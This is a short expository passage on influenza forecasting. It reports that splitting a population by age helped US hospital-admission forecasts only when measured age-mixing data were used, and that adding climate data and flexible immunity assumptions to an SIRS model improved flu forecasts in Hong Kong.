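More detail about a population does not always improve forecasts either. Mihaljevic, Coles and colleagues (2026) found in *epymorph turns spatial epidemic model comparisons into controlled forecasting experiments* that dividing the population by age improved forecasts of hospital admissions in the 2025–2026 US flu season only when the forecasts used measured data on how much the age groups mix.

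Weather gave a clearer gain in Hong Kong, where it can help explain when flu spreads. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* added climate data and more flexible assumptions about immunity to an SIRS model. This improved the WIS by 19% over the plain SIRS model and by 18% over a seasonal ARIMA model. The model predicted the peak to within one week in 78% of forecasts one week ahead and 57% of forecasts four weeks ahead.
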